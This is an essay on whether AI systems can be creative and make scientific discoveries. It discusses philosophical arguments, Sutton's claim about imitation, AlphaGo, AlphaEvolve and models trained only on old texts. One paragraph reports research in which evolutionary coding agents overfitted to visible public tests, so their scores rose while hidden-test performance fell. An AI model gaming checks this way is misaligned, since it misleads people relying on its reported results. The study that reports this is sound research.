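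Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, where researchers study a material world outside themselves. He believes that mathematics and computer science also need an abductive jump, but suggests that in those fields the experience behind it could be of abstract structures, or that aims such as generality and minimality could replace experience. He doesn't develop the idea, and nothing in it requires a body. Most AI research is computer science, and its experiments are programs that an agent can run. A sceptic who wants to apply Zahavy's argument to AI research would therefore first have to explain which physical sensations that research depends on.

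## Does creativity require feelings, curiosity or a stake in the outcome?

A robot with cameras and limbs might still not care about anything. Several philosophers and psychologists think that not caring, more than lacking a body, keeps machines from being creative. They disagree about whether what's missing is purpose, curiosity or a life to lose. Some of their arguments, if correct, would mean there are limits to what a machine can produce, while others only affect whether it deserves credit for what it produces.

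### Accidents, skill and credit

The philosopher Berys Gaut holds that only agents can be creative. If a visitor to a studio accidentally knocks paint onto a canvas and it happens to make a beautiful and original picture, Gaut denies that the visitor was creative. He says the same of someone who mechanically tries every combination, someone who paints by numbers, and a chimpanzee whose trainer has to take the painting away before the animal spoils it. Gaut says these cases lack flair, which Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* breaks down into a relevant purpose, some understanding or skill, judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work.

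Gaut thinks computers lack understanding, and cites Searle's Chinese room argument. Helliwell replies that Gaut sometimes accepts skill in place of understanding, and that a machine could have skill without understanding. Some brilliant athletes make poor coaches, which suggests that people can do something very well without being able to explain it. Gaut describes a skill as an uncommon ability that can be practised and learned, and that counts as an accomplishment. Helliwell argues that some image generators fit this description. In one design, a network makes images, a second scores how well they would pass for real examples, and the first adjusts itself to raise its scores.

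The dispute over flair is about credit. Gaut and his allies treat "creative" as a term of praise, and think that only those responsible for what they do deserve it. The spilled-paint picture is just as beautiful whether or not anyone deserves credit for it. Gaut also calls the chess computer Deep Blue thoroughly uncreative because it searched through positions mechanically, but it still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moody (2025), in *Beyond Stochastic Parrots*, separates product from producer, much as Nanay does, and concludes that early programs such as Deep Blue could make creative products with almost no agency.

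A better reason to care about intentions is that they can be evidence of creative ability. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, argue that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. When someone announces an aim and then achieves it, we have evidence that the result wasn't a fluke and that the person could do something similar again. But other evidence can show the same thing. If a black box kept producing masterpieces and could never explain them, Pearson and colleagues would still call it creative. For forecasting, it is also more useful to ask whether a system will make another discovery, because that is what a company that wants discoveries needs to know. The company can find out by counting both the system's successes and its failed attempts.

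### Curiosity and authenticity

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard compares two carpenters who each build a dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book exactly. The other starts with only a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but Brainard holds that only the second carpenter was creative, because she was trying to find something out. Brainard concludes that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to gain knowledge or understanding. Chatbots lack it, according to Brainard, because it doesn't matter to them whether they learn anything, and they pursue nothing until someone tells them to. Gabora, Ganesh and Bashmakova (2024) argue that researchers exaggerate the role of curiosity even in human creativity when they ignore how people rework their ideas and how their worldviews change.

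Brainard concludes that "AI can create, but it cannot be creative," and is explicit that this is a claim about credit. The conclusion covers only the language models of summer 2023, and Brainard sees no reason in principle why a machine could never be curious. Some of the evidence is out of date. Brainard cites researchers who found that GPT-4 had nowhere to write intermediate steps before answering, but current models write out long chains of reasoning. Brainard also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but this was never good evidence because developers train chatbots in how to talk about themselves.

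In the part of the essay that does concern output, Brainard infers that science still needs curious people to come up with explanations, because AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does. AlphaFold has this limit because its developers trained it to output structures, not because it lacks curiosity. A language model that is no more curious than AlphaFold will propose an explanation if someone asks for one, and researchers can then test it.

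The psychologist Mark Runco separates artificial creativity from authentic creativity, in which people express themselves honestly and make deliberate choices. Runco (2025), in a review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, imagines one student who hands in a polished assignment that a chatbot may have written and another who hands in a rougher one but did the thinking. He says the second student put in more creativity, and a teacher should care about that. Someone who just needed the answer would take the polished version. Runco largely accepts this when he discusses whether submarines swim. He says they don't, because they make no decisions, but he accepts that this is irrelevant if all that matters is getting from one place to another.

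He also claims that people often find problems nobody has given them, whereas AI produces hypotheses only when prompted. If that is right, some questions might never come up in automated research.

### Knowing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, was more concerned with what machines could do. His best-known argument is about relevance. Someone who smells smoke in a kitchen looks at the stove and ignores the colour of the tiles. A program with a database of facts about kitchens has to work out which ones matter now. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, calls this the frame problem, the difficulty of explaining how a system can respond to what is relevant when that depends on context.

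In the 1970s AI researchers tried to solve the problem of picking out relevant facts with "frames", stored descriptions of typical situations and the facts that usually matter in them. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise which situation it was in. It would need another frame to do that, then another to pick that one, and so on without end. People don't face this regress because they are already in a situation. Dreyfus argues in *What Computers Can't Do* that human needs give the situation its structure.

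De Jaegher argues in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* that relevance comes from the need to stay alive. A living thing has to take in food and avoid poison, so some things matter to it from the start. More elaborate concerns also make things relevant, as when De Jaegher decides to go on more forest walks in the Rocky Mountains and hiking boots and bear spray start to stand out. De Jaegher thinks that nothing stands out for AI because it isn't alive, so it can't be truly creative.

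Dreyfus's argument bears directly on output, because a system that can't tell which facts are relevant will do bad work. The argument has held up badly as a prediction about everyday situations. Language models can usually say what matters in a description of a kitchen fire, although nobody gave them frames. They learned this from text written by people who did have needs, so their sense of relevance is second-hand. The argument isn't obsolete, though. In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) directs it at a more recent theory, that the mind works by constantly predicting what it will perceive.

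A second-hand sense of relevance can also reproduce other people's mistakes about what matters. Physicists before Einstein knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal, but most of them treated this as an oddity. A model that learned what was important from their writing might have done the same.

### Evolution and a machine's proof

Evolution by natural selection is a useful test of these arguments, since it has no feelings, purposes or curiosity. *Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) opens with the horned dinosaurs, whose skulls evolved a remarkable variety of horns and frills. Currie and Turner find counterparts in evolution to all three of Boden's kinds of novelty. Sexual reproduction combines existing genes, and populations explore the designs open to them. The move from single cells to multicellular bodies changed which designs were possible, because organisms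 could grow much larger and have cells specialized for different jobs.

Currie and Turner agree that evolution deserves no praise, but think it is creative anyway. Gaut would say that it isn't. They can all agree that the frills exist and that nobody had to feel anything for them to appear, so new designs don't require feelings, even when they open up a new range of possibilities. The comparison is limited because evolution took billions of years and tested its variants by whether they lived or died. De Jaegher could also point out that evolution works on living things, which have a stake in surviving even if they feel nothing.

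AlphaProof, the theorem-proving system that Zahavy helped build, doesn't have to stay alive, and nobody has found evidence that it feels anything. Yet in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into a formal language. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three. A proof checker verified every step, which it could do whether or not AlphaProof cared about the theorem.

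So a system with nothing at stake can solve hard problems, and a process without feelings can change what is possible. But neither example shows a machine with nothing at stake changing the basic concepts of a field. People chose AlphaProof's problems, and its proofs stayed within existing mathematics.

### Questioning a framework that works

Gaut's argument and most of what Brainard and Runco say could be correct without making any difference to what AI produces. Dreyfus's argument and Runco's point about prompting could make a difference. Together they suggest that a system that only solves the problems people in a field set would not need to replace the field's framework, because the framework usually handles those problems. People sometimes replace a framework because something about it bothers them.

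Einstein began his 1905 paper on special relativity by objecting to how the accepted theory explained the current produced when a magnet and a wire move relative to each other. The theory correctly predicted the same current whichever one moved, but it explained the two cases differently. Einstein thought that one phenomenon shouldn't need two explanations. A system that judged theories only by their predictions would have had no reason to look for a new one in this case.

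Einstein's dissatisfaction mattered because it kept him working on a defect that no one had asked him to fix. Something other than a feeling might be able to do that. The first step also may not always require dissatisfaction. Planck introduced his fixed portions of energy and then spent years trying to fit them back into classical physics, while Saccheri was trying to vindicate Euclid. Both men were largely content with the old framework and still produced much of what later overturned it, but it took other people who were less attached to it to see what their results meant.

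The simplest reply is that people can supply the dissatisfaction. A physicist can ask a model to look for places where a theory explains one phenomenon in two ways. An idea that begins with someone else's question can still change a field. Turing, for example, devised his theoretical machine to answer a question posed by the mathematician David Hilbert. Instructions can also push current models away from a standard answer, as the added constraints did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. However, people can only make a specific request if they already suspect where the defect is. A general request will produce a long list of supposed defects, and choosing among them takes research taste.

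Another reply is to build in something that works like curiosity. In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a program for reaching situations that it predicts badly:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is what the program observes next, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what it had predicted, and the reward $r_t$ grows with the gap between them. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained programs this way on dozens of games and simulated environments, and many of them made progress without receiving any points from the game. A well-known flaw of the method is that a program can get stuck in front of a television that shows random pictures, because it never learns to predict them. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 1991 to reward improvement in the predictions instead, which avoids this problem because a program can't get better at predicting random pictures.

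Neither reward would have helped much with the magnet. Both explanations predicted the right current, so there was no error to seek out or reduce. A reward for simpler or more unified explanations would fit better, and Schmidhuber later proposed rewarding programs for finding shorter descriptions of their data. That could work if the program could also continue through detours like Einstein's on the way to general relativity.

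Brainard could object that none of these rewards would matter to the program. Similarly, *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2017) points out that creative programs generally can't explain why they create without referring to their designers' goals. But people didn't choose to be curious either, and presumably got their curiosity from evolution. If a program investigates the same questions as a curious person and keeps at them for as long, the remaining difference is again about credit.

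A system that isn't bothered by anything could also question every assumption by searching systematically through axioms, which Zahavy thinks is possible. There are $2^n - 1$ ways to drop at least one of a theory's $n$ assumptions, or 31 for Euclid's five postulates and more than a million for a theory with twenty. A computer can check that many, but fields also rely on assumptions that nobody has listed. Euclid's first proposition depends on two circles crossing, which his postulates don't guarantee, and mathematicians didn't fill such gaps systematically until the late nineteenth century. A modern proof checker would have rejected the step immediately, but most sciences have nothing comparable.

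The harder part is still recognising which few of the million variations are worth developing. People often rely partly on feelings to decide this, but nobody has shown that a machine would have to.

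## Can a system trained on examples produce something both new and good?

Richard Sutton says in *AI Creativity and Discovery* that language models can't recognise which new ideas are worth keeping. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, recorded the speech in June 2026 for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He begins with an old joke about a referee who calls a paper both novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this criticism applies to generative AI.

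Sutton's argument covers any system that learns only by imitating examples. Such a system picks each token partly by chance from a range of possible ones. Output that follows the training data is good because people made the data good. Any departure from the data comes from chance, so it is new, but nothing has made it good. Sutton concludes that the output is never both new and good. He doesn't mind this in a summary, where anything new is an error, but he thinks it is devastating in science.

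In his account, discovery takes three steps. Variation produces many candidates, evaluation shows which work, and selective retention keeps the best. Natural selection, the scientific method and reinforcement learning all work this way. A model that has only learned to imitate can produce variation, but it can't evaluate its output as it runs, so a valuable novelty "flickers away and is lost".

### Blind variation

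Sutton credits the three steps to the psychologist Donald Campbell, among others. As Simonton (2022) recounts in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. Blind variation need not be random, since someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is also searching blindly. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term never caught on.

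Campbell didn't define blindness precisely. Simonton does so with the help of a formula for how creative an idea is to the person who has it:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

All the quantities run from 0 to 1. $p$ is how likely the idea was to occur to the person at the start, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. An unlikely idea ($p = 0.1$) that works well ($u = 0.9$) and started as an informed hunch ($v = 0.5$) scores about 0.41. An idea scores zero if the person knew in advance exactly how useful it would be.

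Critics of Campbell object that creative people don't guess blindly, because their knowledge guides them. Sutton partly agrees. He says good scientists don't pick theories at random, but some uncertainty about the answer must remain or there is nothing to discover. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues instead that the knowledge behind an informed guess came from earlier trial and error. On this view, a language model's guesses are also informed, but by people's trials rather than its own, since it learned from written records of what had worked.

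Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, had already argued that learning from human data has a limit, because the data can't contain breakthroughs that people haven't made yet. Asking experts to score a model's new ideas doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model can't learn to prefer a strategy that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton want the scores to come from the consequences of an action, such as the measured strength of a new material. They imagine one model that learned to reason from people who lived 5,000 years ago, which explains physical events by spirits, and another that learned from people who lived 300 years ago, which explains them by Newton's mechanics. They think that moving beyond each view required hypotheses and experiments. That is true of much of the history of science, though almost none of the predictions of Newton's theory of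 gravity had failed when Einstein replaced it.

### The arithmetic of luck

Taken literally, "never both" is false. A random variation can be good by luck, and Sutton's remark about novelty flickering away assumes that some of it had value. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000, a system that makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one hit. About 46,000 attempts raise that to 99%. For many tasks, making 46,000 attempts takes little compute, but perhaps only four or five of the 46,000 candidates will be good.

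Finding them takes a checker, and even a fairly accurate one may not be good enough. Suppose it passes every good candidate but also wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the bad ones. The share of accepted candidates that are good is

$$\frac{q}{q+f(1-q)}$$

If $f$ is 1%, the checker accepts the one good candidate out of 10,000 and about 100 bad ones, so only about 1% of what it accepts is good. To raise that share to half, the checker could accept only one bad candidate in 10,000. Proof checkers are easily that reliable, but an expert who reads research proposals almost certainly isn't.

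Better guesses help as much as better checking. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, about 460 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, and the same imperfect checker now produces a list that is half good. A language model can raise $q$ in this way. Sutton divides output into random and copied, but as one commenter on Hacker News pointed out, output can be random and based on training data at once. A program that types random characters will almost never produce working software, but a language model often writes a working program that nobody has written before, because chance determines which program it writes and training makes that program likely to run.

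The model can also check its own work if someone asks it to. Its training data includes many reviews and corrections, and Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, say that current systems can often recognise good solutions that they can't generate. But the model's judgments come from the same data as its ideas, so whatever misled it when it wrote an idea may mislead it again when it judges that idea. A weaker version of Sutton's claim therefore still holds, which is that a system that only imitates can produce something new and good but can't reliably tell which of its new products are good.

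Keeping each improvement matters when a discovery takes several steps. Suppose a program needs four changes, and each attempt at a change has a 1% chance of success. Trying all four at once would succeed on average once in 100 million attempts. If the checker can detect that each correct change is an improvement, and the system keeps it, the search takes about 400 attempts on average.

### How reinforcement learning keeps what works

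Reinforcement learning stores its successes in the model itself. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker scores them. Training then changes the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, roughly as follows:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the answers, $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score. The last term is the direction of change that would make that answer more likely. Answers that scored above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. After many rounds, an approach that the model once tried one time in 10,000 may become its usual one. Variations on that approach that were once too unlikely to turn up are then likely enough to appear. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred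 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) discusses an objection from Hacker News that reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model could already do. Training can't reward an answer that the model never gives. It may make the model more likely to solve a problem on the first try, while adding little to what the original model could have solved in hundreds of tries. The article cites no experiments for this. The objection may well hold for many training runs, but it doesn't describe a limit on reinforcement learning in general. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go without any human games, starting from random play in which a coherent strategy would practically never have appeared.

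### Move 37

The usual example of a machine discovery is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play against versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often. A second network learned from those games to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

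During a match, AlphaGo used the two networks together to search for a move. The first network proposed moves, and the search followed them several moves ahead. The second network, together with quick simulated games, scored the resulting positions. The search spent more time on moves that scored well, and AlphaGo played the move it had explored most. According to its developers, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

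So the system chose the move based on evaluation, even though imitation alone would have made it very unlikely. The evaluation ultimately came from the rules of Go, which determine the winner without relying on anyone's opinion. In Boden's terms, the move was exploratory because the rules had always allowed it.

Sutton counts AlphaGo among the systems capable of true discovery, along with AlphaZero, AlphaProof, AlphaFold and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The last two make his position harder to defend. AlphaFold learned mostly from examples of protein structures that laboratories had already worked out. It still predicts accurate structures for many proteins outside that set, and those predictions are both new and good. Sutton could say that AlphaFold applies a regularity rather than discovering one, but that would conflict with his counting it as capable of true discovery.

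The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that Sutton defines language models too narrowly. That seems right about the systems people now use, since developers train them with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage and often let them run and test their own code. Claude Code, for example, is a language model running in a loop with tools. Sutton partly concedes the point, saying that some language models have become more than imitators and that his limit applies to the extent that they still depend on learning from examples. The Context concludes that his argument works against a language model on its own, but not against one that supplies the variation in a larger system. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that it is an open question how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable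 tasks.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses one component to vary programs and another to evaluate them. The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, code that runs each candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve passes some of the better programs so far to a language model, which writes modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and the higher-scoring ones join the pool that later rounds draw from.

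Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The programs it evolved were usually search methods, each with a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model could thus start a search that checked millions of candidates with little compute. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. The Decoder describes two of AlphaEvolve's records: an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, and a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

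One result from the same experiments supports Sutton's emphasis on variation. Runs that used only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied. However, on a harder problem, the weaker model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

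People still decided what counted as good. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but their problems came with a natural score. They found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles without a smooth score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to find constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In those cases, writing the constraints and rewards may have been much of the discovery.

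A rising score also doesn't show what kind of progress a system is making. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common edit was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to the program's basic design were more likely to raise the score but less common. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

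The same runs show that gains on an imperfect checker can be misleading. On programming-contest problems, the systems could see their scores on public tests, and the researchers later ran the programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, so their gains on the public tests didn't carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by about 1,600 points.

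Language models may also produce less variation than they seem to. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the checker. In each chain, they asked a model to modify a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that the chain had already visited, often by swapping details such as "left" and "right". An older method that replaces random parts of the program didn't get stuck in this way. The programs were tiny, and the model saw only the current one at each step, so it had no way to detect repetition. Still, the training that makes each guess more likely to work also makes the guesses more alike.

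### Stepping stones

The 400-attempt search for four changes works only if each change raises the score. If the first three make no difference, or make things worse, the system discards them and is back to one chance in 100 million of finding all four at once. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley thinks ambitious discoveries usually face this problem. As Budd and Scarfe explain his view, the stepping stones towards a distant goal rarely resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what seems closer to it will discard them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley recommends searching for novelty instead of pursuing the objective.

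He and Joel Lehman tested this in 2011 with a simulated robot in a maze. One program evolved controllers for the robot by rewarding those that ended up closer to the exit. In the harder maze, the direct route led into dead ends, and this program succeeded in only 3 of 40 runs. A second program rewarded controllers for ending up somewhere earlier ones hadn't, regardless of how close that was to the exit. It found the exit in 39 of 40 runs.

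A maze has few places to go, however, so a program that keeps going somewhere new will soon reach the exit. There are far more possible scientific theories, and almost all of them are worthless, so a search for new ones needs some filter besides novelty. One candidate is a 2024 definition from Tim Rocktäschel's team at Google DeepMind, which calls a system open-ended if its products keep surprising an observer but become more predictable as the observer studies them. This excludes random noise, which is always surprising but never becomes more predictable, though it would still include many pointless puzzles.

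Engineers have also kept the fixed goal but applied it less strictly when choosing which programs to keep. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve can divide its programs into separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This protects unusual programs that are not yet competitive. The system in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) goes further and stores every program that runs, whatever its score. When it prompts the language model for a new program, it also includes two contrasting programs from the archive.

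Storing everything is not enough, because somebody must later notice that an old failure has become useful. Mathematicians had Saccheri's theorems for about a century before Lobachevsky and Bolyai saw them as geometry rather than as steps towards a contradiction. A proof checker would have accepted most of those theorems at once, but it would not have distinguished between these two interpretations. This seriously limits generate-and-test as an account of transformational novelty, because the test usually belongs to the old framework. Human committees that fund research by its expected results have the same difficulty, which has nothing to do with bodies or feelings.

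### Does trial inside a computer count as experience?

Silver and Sutton think so. They describe AlphaProof's exchanges with its proof checker as interactive experience, and they treat an agent that runs code and observes what happens as a step in the same direction. People can learn from a system they built, even if it can only return what they put into it. Programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, but nobody knew everything that followed from those rules, and move 37 surprised experts who had spent their lives on the game.

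What they can learn depends on what the computer contains. A computer can run a real game of Go and check a real proof, but a simulated chemical reaction is only as accurate as the chemistry in the simulator. The Sussex circuit could pick up a real radio signal only because it was physical hardware. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning programs never progressed from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

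If trials run inside a computer count as experience, someone can accept that discovery requires experience without concluding that machines can't discover. The obstacle then varies by field, depending on how easily and accurately a machine can test an idea. The Context argues that AI succeeded first in mathematics and programming because checking ideas there takes almost no effort, while most of the natural sciences still rely on slow or ambiguous experiments.

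Sutton would want more than a testing loop. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarises Sutton's view that language models can't learn on the job and that doing so will require a new architecture. He doesn't seem to have in mind an agent that saves its lessons in a file while the model's internal numbers stay fixed. But Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning allows a system to adapt "by any means", including through the text it is currently working with. By that definition, an agent that reads about a failed experiment in its notes and tries something else is learning from experience, at least while it keeps the notes.

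## Can a model trained only on old texts find the science that came later?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it would arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He described the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Hassabis meant it as a test of artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but it also bears on whether groundbreaking creativity requires experience. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms, so a text-only model that made the jump would prove him wrong.

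Five researchers published a more formal Einstein Test in May 2026. The builders first submit their system's design and training procedure, without knowing which historical breakthrough it will be tested on. A committee of experts then picks the breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The system can use only this material, both for training and for reference during the test. The testers tell it which problems scientists of the time were stuck on, without stressing the clues that turned out to matter. The system can also ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results of any that people could have done at the time. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it. The proposal doesn't specify how much time the system gets or how many discoveries it must reproduce.

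A 1911 cutoff is too late to test Zahavy's argument, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. In 1911 he used it to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, getting about half the correct angle. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would already have read about the jump it was meant to make. It would still have to find the field equations, but Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly do that. (Einstein's step to curved spacetime, in 1912, was arguably a second jump.) To test whether a machine can reach the equivalence principle, the texts should stop around the end of 1906, after special relativity but before Einstein had this idea.

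### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an even earlier cutoff. He trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text written before 1900 and wanted it to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes the results, drawing on a *Nature* feature by the science writer Philip Ball. Hla gave the model observations that physicists could already make at the time, including the photoelectric effect, along with the elevator thought experiment.

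In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light were a continuous wave, one would expect brighter light to give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light knocks out more electrons, while the energy of each one depends on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in separate portions, each proportional to the frequency $\nu$. The fastest electrons then leave with energy

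$$E_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $W$ is the energy an electron needs to escape from the metal.

One of the model's answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which Zhang considers close to the idea of a light quantum. But pulses alone don't explain the effect, because the explanation depends on the link between the energy of each portion of light and its frequency. The idea of pulses also wasn't new. In the late 1890s, the physicist George Stokes proposed that the newly discovered X-rays were a great many independent pulses in the ether. The model may have been applying his idea to ordinary light, which would make the answer combinational.

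The model failed most of the time. Zhang reports that it could write plausible-sounding physics but was usually imitating the phrasing of old texts, without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Zahavy claims that Einstein needed remembered sensations of falling and being pushed to arrive at a principle about gravity. Even a good answer on general relativity would have been little evidence for or against this, because the model's instructions included the elevator scene. Einstein had to think of that scene himself, but the model was given it by someone who already knew the theory it led to.

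### Talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, the largest old-text model in the published comparisons. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

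Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question as an example of what such models could eventually be used to test. Talkie can't be used for his test, because people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by 1930. It could be tested on later discoveries, and they give as examples Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, a 1935 helicopter patent and a 1942 patent on photocopying.

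They did test whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They showed several old-text models of different sizes a few short Python programs, then gave them new problems with 100 tries at each. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, which is real generalisation, though a long way from a new concept.

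### Later knowledge leaks in

Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, says the two main difficulties with these models are finding enough old text and keeping later text out. Levine and colleagues built a filter for anachronistic phrases, but some later text still got into the training data for their model, Talkie. Some modern documents carry the wrong date, and some old books have a recent introduction or footnotes. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several of the laws he signed. Its answers also referred to the United Nations and the division of Germany.

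Small leaks are hard to avoid at this scale. Suppose 1% of a 260-billion-token collection actually dates from after the cutoff, and a filter catches 99.9% of that. About 2.6 million tokens still get through, enough for some twenty books, and a single popular introduction to relativity among them would ruin the test.

Researchers check for leaks partly by measuring how much a text surprises the model. The usual measure is the number of bits per byte,

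$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln p(\text{text})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

where $p(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A less expected text scores higher. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, applied this to one-sentence descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Their own model and other old-text models were more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

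That is good evidence that the cutoff has a large effect on what a model knows, but it can't show that no later text got into the training data. A single leaked chapter on relativity would barely change an average over thousands of events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a project on classical Chinese, reports that surprise at later events rose even in a model whose training collection included the history used for the test. The rise was also gradual and began before the official cutoff, because the court chronicles that made up most of the material for the last dynasty stopped in 1820. A relativity test would have a similar problem, since the papers that matter most come from the last year or two before the cutoff.

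Developers can also let modern knowledge in after the first stage of training. When Levine and colleagues taught Talkie to follow instructions, they had a Claude model score its answers, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in lists after this training. If someone trained an old-text model on physics in the same way, a judge that knows relativity might reward answers that move towards it. Luo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by accepting only training answers whose words come from the old source text, apart from a short list of words such as "the". A Claude model wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, but their own old-text model wrote the questions for a second set of about 288,000.

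*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after a cutoff date, such as 1906, doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, although this would be much easier than training a model only on old texts. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol that fully controls which documents a model can look up, but treats what the model already learned in training as an unsolved threat.

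Researchers can also test far stronger models by using modern ones with a very recent cutoff. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that produced 103 research hypotheses using models from before January 2026, and reports that 40 of them appeared in papers published after that date. Nobody verified that the matches were accurate, however. Hypotheses labelled as already existing also turned up in later papers more often than those labelled new, although that difference was no longer statistically significant with labels from a different model. An idea that appears in someone else's paper within months was probably one that the field was about to have anyway. This test would probably have missed Einstein's 1907 idea, because few physicists would have matched it to anything published in 1908.

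### Why the failures prove little

The models trained on old texts so far do poorly at much easier tasks than finding later science. Luo and colleagues gave several of them multiple-choice science questions from school exams, on which guessing would score about 25%. They list Hla's model as GPT-1900 and call their own TypewriterLM.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
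|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

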